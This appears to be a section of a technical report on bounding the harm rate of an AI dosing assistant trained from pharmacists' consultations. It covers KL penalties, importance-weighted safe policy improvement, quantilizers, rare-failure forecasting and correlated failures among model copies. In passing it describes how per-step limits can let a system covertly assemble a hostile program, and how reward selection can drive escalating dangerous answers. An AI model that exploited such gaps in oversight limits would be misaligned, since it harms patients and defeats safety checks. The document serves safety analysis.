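### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

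It is no longer safe to assume that all cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty, as Cohen and colleagues described them in 2024. Much recent training aims to improve reasoning on problems whose answers a program can check, and many developers have found that the penalty hinders this training. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists several projects that dropped it, including DAPO, Dr. GRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo, and two that kept it, Light-R1 and Logic-RL. Another project, Skywork-OR1, dropped it after finding that it kept the model too close to its starting point and that scores on a mathematics contest stopped improving. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) found that small models could become more accurate and more concise without it.

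The penalty is still used. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that it is the default in popular training software and in the original version of GRPO, a widely used algorithm. *iGRPO* (2026), a later variant, keeps it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the training objective for a leading open model includes the penalty, but that its best strength varies by subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none can work better. This evidence comes from open models and published research, so it does not establish what closed laboratories do.

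Without a penalty, β is zero and the factor e^(1/β) is unbounded, so the objective gives the assistant no inherited guarantee. A nominal penalty may not help much either. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that several common ways of adding the penalty bias the direction of training, and that one of them is equivalent to having no penalty.

Some penalties also use the wrong reference policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains its comparison models from scratch, penalizes divergence from a recent snapshot of the system being trained. This keeps training stable, but the snapshot changes along with the system, so small changes can add up. If each update made a reply at most 1.02 times as likely, a thousand updates could make it about 400 million times as likely, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained for thousands of steps.

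Training for reward may start from a model that imitates other models rather than people. DeepSeek-AI first used reinforcement learning to train specialist models for six fields, then had them produce data for the final model. A system that starts as a copy of such specialists inherits their harm rate, which nobody can infer from the pharmacists' rate.

A service can still restore a limit after training, whatever the method, because the final system and the imitator are both programs that can report their probabilities. It draws a reply a from the final system and sends it with probability

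min(1, c × im(a)/final(a))

Otherwise a pharmacist answers. The assistant then sends each reply by itself with probability at most c × im(a), and the pharmacists' answers add at most p, so

h ≤ c × (imitator's harm rate) + p

This derivation from the ratio bounds does not appear in any of these papers. With a perfect copy and c = 10, the limit is 11 dangerous answers in a million. With the copy trained on a million recorded consultations, the limit is about 2.3 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the learning error. The check also undoes much of the training. If reward training has made a typical reply thousands of times as likely as it was under the imitator, almost every reply will fail the check, and the pharmacists will again have to answer most of the questions.

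## Testing an improved policy against the human baseline

All the limits so far depend on how far the assistant's policy has moved from the pharmacists'. A service that wants to keep the gains from reward training can instead propose a policy it expects to do better than the pharmacists, and deploy it only if it can show from their logged consultations, with confidence 1 − δ, that the policy does no worse. The policy can then differ greatly from theirs, as long as the log contains enough evidence about what it does differently.

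### Reweighting the pharmacists' consultations

The service needs the average score of a policy it has never run. Importance weighting, the same correction that importance sampling applies to rare outputs, estimates this from the pharmacists' consultations by counting each one more or less heavily, according to how likely the new policy is to produce it:

E_new[score] = Σ new(e) × score(e) = Σ dem(e) × (new(e)/dem(e)) × score(e) = E_dem[weight × score]

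The weight is the probability ratio for the whole episode, with one factor per reply.

Suppose pharmacists refer 5% of patients to a doctor and the new policy would refer 10%. Each logged referral has a weight of 2, and every other consultation has a weight of 0.90/0.95, about 0.95. If referred patients rate the service 0.6 on average and the others 0.8, the pharmacists' average rating is 0.79. The weighted average is 0.78, which is the average rating the new policy would get.

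The log contains no replies that the pharmacists never give. If the new policy recommends a medicine they never recommend to one patient in ten, the weighted average counts those patients as zero. This is safe for ratings, which are never negative, because it only makes the new policy look worse. But it is dangerous when measuring harm, because any injury from the medicine also counts as zero.

### A lower confidence bound

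A weighted average can be high by luck, so the service needs a number that the true average is unlikely to fall below. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by Philip Thomas and two colleagues, uses a bound from their companion paper, *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). Let Y be the weighted score of a consultation, cut down to c whenever it exceeds c. With m consultations and a sample variance V, the bound is

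mean(Y) − √(2V ln(2/δ)/m) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(m − 1))

Cutting large scores can only lower the average, so the bound remains valid. The second term accounts for variation in the sample. The third accounts for large values missing from the sample, so a smaller c shrinks this term but discards more of the score. The method chooses c on a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

Suppose the service has 10,000 test consultations with a mean of 0.80 and a variance of 1, and c = 10. With δ = 5%, the bound is 0.80 − 0.027 − 0.009, or about 0.764. The new policy passes if the pharmacists average 0.75 and fails if they average 0.77.

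### Choosing on one part of the record, testing on another

If the service tried many policies on the same data and kept one that passed, the bound would no longer hold. With 100 bad policies and an independent 5% chance of passing for each, at least one would pass 99.4% of the time. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, therefore use separate data for a single test:

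1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. On the training set, search for the policy with the best predicted performance among those predicted to pass. If there are none, take the policy with the highest predicted lower bound.
3. Compute the lower bound for this one candidate on the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the required performance, return the candidate. Otherwise return "no solution found".

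In the last case, the pharmacists carry on as before. The probability that the method returns a policy below the required performance is at most δ. With δ = 0.05, if the search only ever produces bad candidates, about one in 20 may pass, and all of those will be bad, so the bound doesn't mean that 95% of the policies that pass are good.

With little training data, the search tends to find candidates that look excellent and then fail the test. Thomas and colleagues counter this by mixing the candidate with the starting policy. If pharmacists refer 40% of patients, an equal mixture must refer between 20% and 70%. They choose the proportions by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training set.

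They also tried two tighter bounds, Student's t-test and the bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies). Both rely on approximations that can fail when a few weights are very large. On Mountain Car, which Carey also used, they found an improvement with the bound above using 900 episodes, or 400 with cross-validation, and could find one with the bootstrap using as few as 50. Across their three tasks, one using real advertising data, bad policies passed less than 0.6% of the time, against an allowed 5%. This is good evidence that the procedure works for average performance.

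Each further test adds to the chance of error. The original paper put the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 5%, the limit reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Keeping the limit at 5% over a year of weekly tests requires a δ of about 0.1% per test.

Reusing the test set is also risky. If engineers read the test consultations to find out why a candidate failed, they may fit the next candidate to those consultations, and the limit of kδ no longer applies. The limit still holds if they learn only that a candidate failed and stop at the first one that passes, because the training data alone then determine which candidate comes next.

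### Certifying a rare harm

A good average rating provides almost no information about rare harm. If a new policy kills one patient in 1,000 and each death scores zero, the average falls by at most 0.001. The policy with a lower bound of 0.764 would still pass easily against pharmacists who average 0.75. The service therefore has to test harm separately, scoring each harmful consultation 1 and every other consultation 0.

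Suppose no logged consultation was harmful, and the new policy never gives any consultation more than 100 times the pharmacists' probability. Its harm rate is then at most 100p, and the 3/n rule for clean records gives, with 95% confidence,

h ≤ 100 × 3/n = 300/n

To certify a harm rate below one in 100,000, the service needs 30 million test consultations, which take three years to collect at ten million a year. If the service also reserves a fifth of its record for choosing the policy, it needs 37.5 million consultations in total. The general bound, reversed to give an upper limit on harm, would require 86 million test consultations because it also has to cover records that contain some harm.

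The invented pharmacists could not provide such a record. They give one dangerous answer in a million, so they would give about 30 in those 30 million consultations, and the chance of their giving none is about one in ten trillion. The example works only for demonstrators far safer than the level the service wants to certify.

Suppose instead that the log contains 30 harmful consultations and the new policy assigns each of them half the probability that the pharmacists did. The weighted estimate is one harm in two million, better than the pharmacists' rate. But the upper limit is about 2.9 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the term for large values missing from the sample. A harm that never appeared in the log could be 100 times as likely under the new policy. If the same pattern continued, the service would need about 92 million consultations to certify a harm rate of at most one in 100,000,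 and about 1.8 billion to certify that the new policy is no worse than the pharmacists.

With a maximum ratio of 2 instead of 100, about 55 million would be enough to show that it is no worse. The ratio therefore still matters when the service tests for harm directly. The service can enforce a maximum with the check from reward training, which hands a reply to a pharmacist when its ratio is too high.

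The choice of statistical test matters even more. If no logged consultation was harmful, every weighted harm score is zero, and so is the sample's standard deviation. The t-test then gives an upper limit of exactly zero harm, even after 30 consultations, and the bootstrap does the same because it can only resample zeros. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) rightly uses importance weighting to test a separate safety measure before releasing a policy, but it uses the t-test. That may be reasonable for a measure that varies from episode to episode, but if the harm is a lethal dose, which may never appear in the logs, the test could certify almost any policy.

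### What the log has to contain

Calculating the weights requires the probability of each reply under the pharmacists' policy, but a transcript shows only which reply they gave. The service could estimate the probabilities with a model trained on the record, but this would introduce new errors. If the estimates are 5% too high for each of 20 replies, the consultation's weight comes out 2.7 times too small. Errors on rare replies can be worse. If pharmacists give a certain dangerous reply once in 10,000 times in some situation, and the model estimates once in 100, each logged case receives a hundredth of its proper weight, and the new policy looks a hundred times safer than it is. Training on log loss does little to prevent such errors.

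The service can avoid the problem by first running the imitator under supervision and logging its consultations. Because the imitator is a program, it can output its own probabilities. The imitator then becomes the baseline, and the log also shows how much harm the imitator does.

The log must also include harms. If only one in ten reaches it, the 30 million consultations become 300 million. When nobody has recorded scores, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) infers them from people's rankings of demonstrations. The method keeps many possible scoring rules, weights each by how well it explains the rankings, and looks for a performance level that the new policy reaches under most of them. It doesn't need the demonstrator's probabilities. On Atari games, it generated 100,000 candidate rules in five minutes on a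 laptop, and the spread of the scores they gave helped to reveal policies that exploited a flawed scoring rule. But the rules can reflect only differences that people noticed when they ranked the demonstrations, so they would still miss a drug interaction that nobody knows about.

Long episodes make the weights unstable. Suppose the factor for each reply is equally likely to be 1.5 or 0.5. The average weight stays at 1, but after 20 replies the largest possible weight is about 3,300 and more than half of all consultations have a weight below 0.06, so a few unusual consultations largely determine the estimate. With a maximum weight of 3,300, certifying a harm rate below one in 100,000 from a clean log would take about a billion consultations.

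### Copying the human where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, avoid weighting whole episodes. They note earlier work showing that methods based on importance weighting can need an amount of data that grows exponentially with the length of the task. Their method instead uses the record to estimate how the environment responds to each action in each situation. It departs from the baseline only for actions that the record contains often enough:

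1. Count how often each action appears in each situation.
2. Wherever the count is below a threshold N, give the action exactly the baseline's probability.
3. Give the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action has the best estimated long-term result.

In the paracetamol example, if the record contains too few referrals to a doctor, the new policy refers 5% of the time, as the pharmacists did. If asking for the child's weight seems to work better than answering from age, the policy asks for the weight the other 95% of the time.

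The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's average total reward falls short of the baseline's by no more than

ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) × √((2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S/δ)) − estimated gain

Here S is the number of situations, A the number of actions and V the largest possible size of the total reward. The discount factor γ sets how much each step's reward counts relative to the previous step's. The estimated gain is how much better the new policy performs in the model built from the record.

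The threshold N has to be very high for this to guarantee much. With 100 situations, three actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = 5%, keeping ζ at 0.1 without relying on any estimated gain requires about 100 million examples of each action the policy changes. In practice, researchers set N much lower by trial and error. Laroche and colleagues found that the method then beat its competitors both on average and in the worst 1% of runs, over 100,000 random datasets per setting. A looser variant, which may reduce the probability of an action with few examples but not raise it, did better still in most tests, although it has no proof of safety.

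Most of that number comes from the 2^S term, which allows for every situation to lead to every other. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by treating each step with many possible outcomes as a chain of yes-or-no steps. The first determines whether the first outcome or one of the others occurs, the second does the same for the remaining outcomes, and so on. This changes the proof but not the algorithm. The required count then grows with the logarithm of the number of situations instead of roughly in proportion to it. In the example, it falls from about 100 million to about 20 million.

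*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) gives a bound that depends on how many situation-action pairs pass the threshold, so extra data about other pairs does not loosen it.

Relaxing the rule has proved harder. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) allows small changes even to actions that appear rarely in the record, with smaller changes where uncertainty is greater. Its general guarantee assumes that uncertainty about the next step is never much larger than uncertainty about the current one. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, show that this assumption can fail in a simple case. If a question leads to 100 equally likely answers, each answer appears in the record about a hundredth as often as the question, so the uncertainty after an answer is at least ten times as large as at the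 question. They prove safety for a repaired version that also requires the change to be an improvement under the estimated model. In their tests of the provably safe methods, the bounds became useful only with huge amounts of data.

Baseline bootstrapping also requires knowing how likely the pharmacists were to choose each action, though *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) studies the case where these probabilities must be estimated from the record. Patients' messages rarely repeat word for word, so the service would have to decide which messages count as the same situation.

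The guarantee's main weakness for rare harm is that it concerns average reward. A thousand examples of an action can show that it usually works well, but they would probably not include an injury that follows it once in 10,000 times. The new policy could then choose that action for nearly everyone. Reducing ζ from 0.1 to one in a million would multiply the required number of examples by ten billion.

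### Safety tests for language models

A language model can write new replies to old questions, so a service can test those replies directly without weighting the pharmacists' own. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) apply the split between choosing and testing in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. They train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness. They then train the language model to maximize helpfulness while keeping a deliberately high estimate of its average harmfulness below a limit. The trained language model answers held-out prompts, and the method returns it only if a t-test puts its average harmfulness below the limit with confidence 1 − δ. Otherwise the result is again "no solution found".

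In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model by this standard. That is just enough trials to support a 10% limit. In a separate comparison with one run at each of five cost limits, the new method met all five, while an earlier method without the final test exceeded the two strictest.

However, the theorem controls only the average score from a learned cost model, and it assumes that prompts in use resemble those in the test. Suppose harmless replies score −5 and lethal ones score 20. A system whose replies are lethal 20% of the time would have an average cost of zero, which would meet a limit of zero. In the experiments, the cost model still classed between 1% and 3% of replies as harmful. A dosing service would need to test the share of replies that are harmful, not the average cost of all replies, using a test that works even when the sample contains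 no harmful replies.

Such a test needs far fewer cases than the log if pharmacists judge the replies. If they examine 300,000 of the new policy's replies and find none dangerous, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one in 100,000 on its rate of dangerous replies. The log required 30 million consultations for the same bound, because each harm could be 100 times as likely under the new policy. But pharmacists who see only the reply can't tell what happened to the patient, which the log can show.

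Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use the log to decide how far a new policy may depart from a safe one. They give each reply a probability proportional to

min(new(a), β × safe(a))

This is the safe policy when β is very small and the new policy when β is large. The method starts from the smallest β and raises it in steps. At each one, it uses importance weighting to estimate the harm rate from the safe policy's log, adds one imaginary consultation with the worst possible harm and the largest possible weight, and stops before the total exceeds the user's limit. The search order is fixed and every smaller β must also pass, so the method cannot pick a setting just because it looks safe by luck.

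If the log contains no harm and the largest weight is 100, the estimate is about 100/(n + 100), so a limit of one in 100,000 requires about ten million consultations. That is a third of the earlier figure, but the guarantee is weaker because it covers the harm rate averaged over all the logs the service might have collected. An unlucky log can still lead to a policy that exceeds the limit.

The theorem also adds a term for how much the chosen β would change if one record were different. When harm scores 1 and the limit is one in 100,000, this term is almost equal to the average relative change in β. That average change would have to be around one in 100,000 or less for the guarantee to be useful.

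Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that proposed sequences in a simulated protein design task. Without the method, over 80% of the model's proposals were soon breaking the design rules. With it, they could hold that rate near a chosen level. Moderate limits, above 60%, slightly improved the results because the model wasted fewer attempts, but those limits are tens of thousands of times looser than a dosing service would need.

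## Long outputs, many episodes and many copies

Nearly all the bounds so far apply to one consultation, and those on selection assume a single question and answer. A deployed assistant holds millions of long conversations, with many copies running at once. Longer conversations can weaken a bound exponentially, while more consultations raise the expected number of harms only in proportion. For a fixed number of consultations, running more copies doesn't change the expected number of harms, but it can make them happen together.

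### Selecting once or at every step

Suppose the service keeps the better half of the assistant's possible outputs. If it ranks whole consultations, no consultation becomes more than twice as likely. If it ranks the possible replies at each of 20 steps and keeps the better half each time, the factors multiply:

2^20 = 1,048,576

For a perfect copy of the pharmacists, the first method gives an upper limit on harm of two in a million consultations. The second gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative because the rate of harm can't exceed 1.

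Gradual escalation can increase the risk by the full factor. Suppose a parent asks a pharmacist 20 times whether to give slightly more medicine. The pharmacist agrees half the time, regardless of earlier answers, and the total dose is dangerous only if the pharmacist agrees every time. This happens in about one such consultation in a million. If parents rate agreement higher than refusal, an assistant that keeps only the higher-rated half of the replies at each step will agree all 20 times in every such consultation.

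MIRI notes that Taylor's quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In a simple example, a player names a number between 0 and 1 in each of two games and scores that number. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. A quantilizer that keeps the best eighth of all pairs picks uniformly among those that add up to at least 1.5. If it instead keeps the best eighth in each game separately, both numbers are above 0.875, which has a 1 in 64 chance under the base distribution. If all the harm comes from such pairs, selecting separately multiplies the expected harm by 64, while selecting pairs multiplies it by at most 8.

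The factor for separate selection would stay at 8 if the total harm were the sum of the harms from each game, but assuming this can be dangerous. Taylor imagined a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, with each choice equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record the trades as ones and zeros, and after a million trades it runs the file as a program. The trading system could write a hostile program this way without making any trade more than twice as likely as under the base distribution. Selecting the better half of each trade separately would be very unlikely to produce that program by accident, but a limit on each trade does not rule it out.

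To keep the factor for 20 steps at 2, the factor at each step must be at most 2^(1/20), or about 1.035. The assistant could then discard only the worst 3.4% of replies at each step. Ranking whole outputs allows more selection, and it works well for a leaflet that the assistant writes in one go. In a conversation, the patient writes half the text, so the service would have to simulate the patient's messages before it could rank whole conversations.

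A compromise is to assume that hidden harm adds up over the situations the system passes through, including those its earlier replies led to. The bound then depends on how much more time the system spends in any situation than the demonstrator does. The pharmacists hardly ever reach the situation "has already agreed 19 times", so a limit on time spent there would cover the escalating dose. A computer can efficiently find the best policy under this assumption for small tasks with known rules, but a text line has far too many possible conversations.

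Language models write one token at a time, so the effects of even mild selection can compound. A common setting discards the least likely tokens at each step. If these hold 10% of the probability each time, an answer of 200 tokens can become (1/0.9)^200, or about 1.4 billion, times as likely. The setting also rules out any answer that needs a discarded token, so it may well reduce harm overall. A service would need other evidence to show this.

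KL divergence also builds up over an output. Cohen and colleagues note that a language model's total KL divergence is the expected sum of its divergences at each step. A limit of 0.1 nats per token allows 25.6 nats over 256 tokens, and 13.8 nats are enough to make a one-in-a-million harm certain. The 20-nat budget that allowed their silent teacher averaged only 0.08 nats per token. A service that sets its limit per token therefore has to multiply it by the number of tokens in the longest consultation it allows before it can bound the risk of harm.

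### When a small rate meets a large number

For separate consultations, the expected harms add:

expected harms = N × h

where N is the number of consultations and h is the harm rate. This holds even if the harms are not independent. At one in a million, a billion consultations bring an expected 1,000 harms.

The requirement is much stricter if the service must cause no harm at all. The chance that N independent consultations cause no harm is (1 − h)^N, or about e^(−Nh). For a 99% chance of no harm in a billion consultations, h must be about one in 100 billion. Confirming such a rate with the 3/n rule would take 300 billion consultations without harm. At the pharmacists' rate, the chance of no harm falls below 99% after about 10,000 consultations.

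The average number of harms and the chance of at least one harm are close only when both are small. Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. They approximate the chance of at least one harm in a day by the average, which is 1. The exact chance is 63%, because some days have two or more harms and others have none. This difference soon stops mattering as scale grows: *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that with more than a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability can produce many failures.

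The expected number of harms can also mask a small chance of disaster. The assistant that stops when its plausible models disagree had a harm rate of at most p + α/w, where α/w is the chance that the true policy leaves its top set. If α/w is one in ten million, a million consultations bring at most 1.1 expected harms, 1 from p and 0.1 from α/w. The 0.1 comes from a one-in-ten-million chance that all million consultations go wrong, so the service will almost certainly never see any of those extra harms.

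### Forecasting failures that tests have not shown

A service can seldom run as many tests as it will have consultations, so it may have to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues do this from the ten riskiest queries in a test set. They convert each query's probability P of a bad answer to a score, −ln(−ln P), which makes their formula a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, predicts such a line for the highest scores in many distributions.

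To test misuse forecasts, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

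For a text line, the more useful forecast may be the chance of at least one bad answer when each query gets one reply:

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

The chance of at least one harm can be close to 1 even if no single query is likely to cause harm. With 1,000 test queries, forecasts of this chance had an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, or a factor of about 20, compared with 2.5 powers of ten for the simpler method. The forecasts are useful for deciding whether a problem is likely to appear, but less useful for promising that it won't, since a service forecast to cause one harm could easily cause twenty.

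The simulated deployments were also at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion consultations means extrapolating by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but nobody can check this without running tests at that scale.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain that the line is likely to fail when the scores curve away from it or when the test set lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts in use would include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and the forecast is too low. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, it underestimated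 the highest probability of a reply beginning with an offensive word for all eleven language models. In Jones and colleagues' own tests, only 34% of forecasts were too low.

They propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small test set and a large pretend deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. They allow only changes that lower risk scores, so that the model doesn't become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error about sixtyfold, compared with less than sixfold for training that aimed only to reduce risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version typically gave about a threefold improvement. The training inputs presumably have to include the rare kinds of failure, so this doesn't solve the problem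 of a drug interaction that nobody knows about.

Drawing several answers to each question has a similar limit. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n answers per question determine only n averages of the underlying distribution of rates across questions (the mean, the mean square and so on). Suppose the service draws one answer to each question and finds that 1% are harmful. Perhaps 1% of questions always get a harmful answer, or perhaps every question gets one 1% of the time. If patients ask each question 100 times, 1% of questions will get at least one harmful answer in the first case and 63% in the second. The counts fit both cases, so any forecast that chooses between them relies on the fitted curve. The paper therefore recommends publishing the full range of forecasts that fit the counts.

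More precise estimates for individual questions would at least give these methods better data. Parulekar and Liu suggest using their estimates of single rare events this way, and Angell and colleagues report that their estimates helped predict average and worst-case harm on unseen queries.

### Why copies fail together

Suppose a drug company introduces a confusing new label, and each of a pharmacy service's 1,000 pharmacists has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of misreading it and harming one patient that day. The service could instead run 1,000 copies of an assistant that has a one-in-1,000 chance of having learned to misread such labels. The expected number of injuries is one in both cases. The pharmacists will usually injure zero, one or two patients, while the copies will almost always injure none but have a one-in-1,000 chance of injuring 1,000.

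If the local hospitals have enough antidote for nine patients, a tenth injury could be fatal. The chance that ten or more pharmacists misread the label is about one in nine million, while the chance that ten or more copies misread it is one in 1,000. The chance that all 1,000 pharmacists misread it is 10^(−3,000), so a disaster that required all 1,000 errors would in practice never happen with independent humans. With the copies, it would be as likely as a single injury.

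The bounds for single consultations don't cover such a disaster, because it is not an event within one consultation. The service could treat a whole day of consultations as one episode, but the learning error would then have to be small over the whole day.

Perfect copies would avoid this problem if they used separate random numbers. If the pharmacists misread the label one time in 1,000, each copy would misread it with the same probability, independently of the others. Imperfect copies share a learning error, which is fixed once training ends. If the assistant always sends its most likely reply, there is also no randomness, so every copy gives the same answer to the same message.

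Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much of the variation remains when many systems act together. If each system's error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two systems' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the number of systems, N, grows, but the second does not. In the label example, ρ is 0 for the pharmacists and 1 for the copies. The number of injuries has a standard deviation of about 1 with the pharmacists and 32 with the copies.

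They also measured how similarly seven language models behaved in 64 simulated trading decisions, after removing the part of each decision explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining variance was 0.021 for one model, and combining more models could not reduce it below 0.010. More capable models behaved more alike, whether or not they came from the same company. The evidence is suggestive, but the 21 pairs they compared came from only seven models, so they were far from independent and the statistical tests probably overstate the certainty.

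Agreement among models is useful when their shared judgement is right. In a simulated market, adding language models brought prices closer to the true value. But when every model read the same commentary falsely claiming that the asset was overvalued, adding models increased pricing errors to five to seven times the baseline. A rumour about a medicine could similarly mislead copies of a dosing assistant if they all read the same news.

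Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, reach a similar conclusion for groups of AI agents built on one model. In their preliminary analysis, the shared model creates a risk of large losses that adding more agents does not reduce. The model is also an attractive target because an attacker can use one exploit against every agent. They recommend limiting dependence on any single model in advance, since monitoring cannot undo irreversible harm. Their numbers are illustrative, so the analysis shows how such a risk could arise but not how large it is.

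The health service could use models from several companies, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that even apparently independent models may share weaknesses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82.

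Those correlations probably exaggerate how much the models share faults. The study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two excellent forecasters who both give 50% to a coin toss will always have the same error. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the broader point that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models. Two models may agree just because some questions are easy and others hard. For the antidote shortage, though, the cause of the agreement doesn't matter, because using several models gives no protection if a label is hard enough that they all misread it.

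Pharmacists can also fail together, for example when their reference book has a misprint, so it would be wrong to compare the copies with independent pharmacists. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) cites a finding by Knight and Leveson that programs developed independently still had correlated failures. A fair comparison would use the rate at which pharmacists actually fail together. The service would have to estimate that rate from days when something went wrong for all of them.

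A limit on the probability ratio in every situation would help here. If pharmacists make mistakes independently, and each copy is at most twice as likely as a pharmacist to misread the label whatever the other copies do, the chance of ten or more injuries is at most about one in 22,000. That is about 400 times the pharmacists' chance, but far below the one in 1,000 for copies that share the mistake. A limit that holds only on average doesn't give this protection, because it allows a large error in an uncommon situation, and a new label can put every copy in that situation on the same morning.

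### Adding up the pharmacist case

This example combines the parts of the calculation for one plausible deployment. The service trains its assistant on a million recorded consultations, sends the best of 16 drafts, and handles a million new consultations from similar patients. As before, each consultation is one question and one answer, and ln(|Π|/δ) is 100. The last column shows what the final limit would be if the service could remove that part alone.

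| Part of the calculation | Value | Limit so far | Final limit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists' own harm | One in a million | 1 in a million | 3,200 harms |
| Learning error | Squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.0001 | 229 in a million | 16 harms |
| Best-of-16 | Factor of up to 16 | 3,669 in a million | 229 harms |
| New consultations | One million | 3,669 harms | 0.004 harms in one consultation |

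The limit is therefore about 3,700 harms, while the pharmacists would be expected to cause one. Expanding the square in the Hellinger bound shows where they come from:

16 × 1,000,000 × (p + 2√(2dp) + 2d) = 16 + 453 + 3,200

Here d is the squared Hellinger distance. The first term is the pharmacists' own harm after selection, the middle term combines that harm with learning error, and the last comes from learning error alone. Perfectly safe pharmacists would lower the limit by only 13%, while a perfect copy of them would lower it by more than 99%. With ten times as many recorded consultations, the limit would fall to about 480.

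Two of the assumptions could make the result much worse. If the service chose the best of 16 at each of 20 replies, the factor could be as high as 16^20, and the limit would be all one million consultations. The bound on learning error can also fail with probability δ, which at 1% adds as many as 10,000 expected harms, more than everything else in the table. Lowering δ to one in a million reduces this addition to at most one harm and raises the main limit only from about 3,700 to about 4,000, because the bound depends on the logarithm of δ.

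The figure of 3,700 is for the worst assistant that the assumptions allow, one whose copying errors are all dangerous and whose dangerous answers always score best. An assistant could cause less harm than the pharmacists if its errors were mostly harmless and its scoring program gave dangerous answers low scores. The service can't tell from the calculation which of these assistants it has.

A small test can help. If the true rate were 3.7 in 1,000, pharmacists who reviewed 1,000 of the selected answers would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that was dangerous. If they reviewed 300,000 answers, the number considered earlier for testing a new policy, and found none dangerous, the limit would fall from 3,700 harms to about ten, at least for dangers the reviewers can recognize and patients like those in the test.
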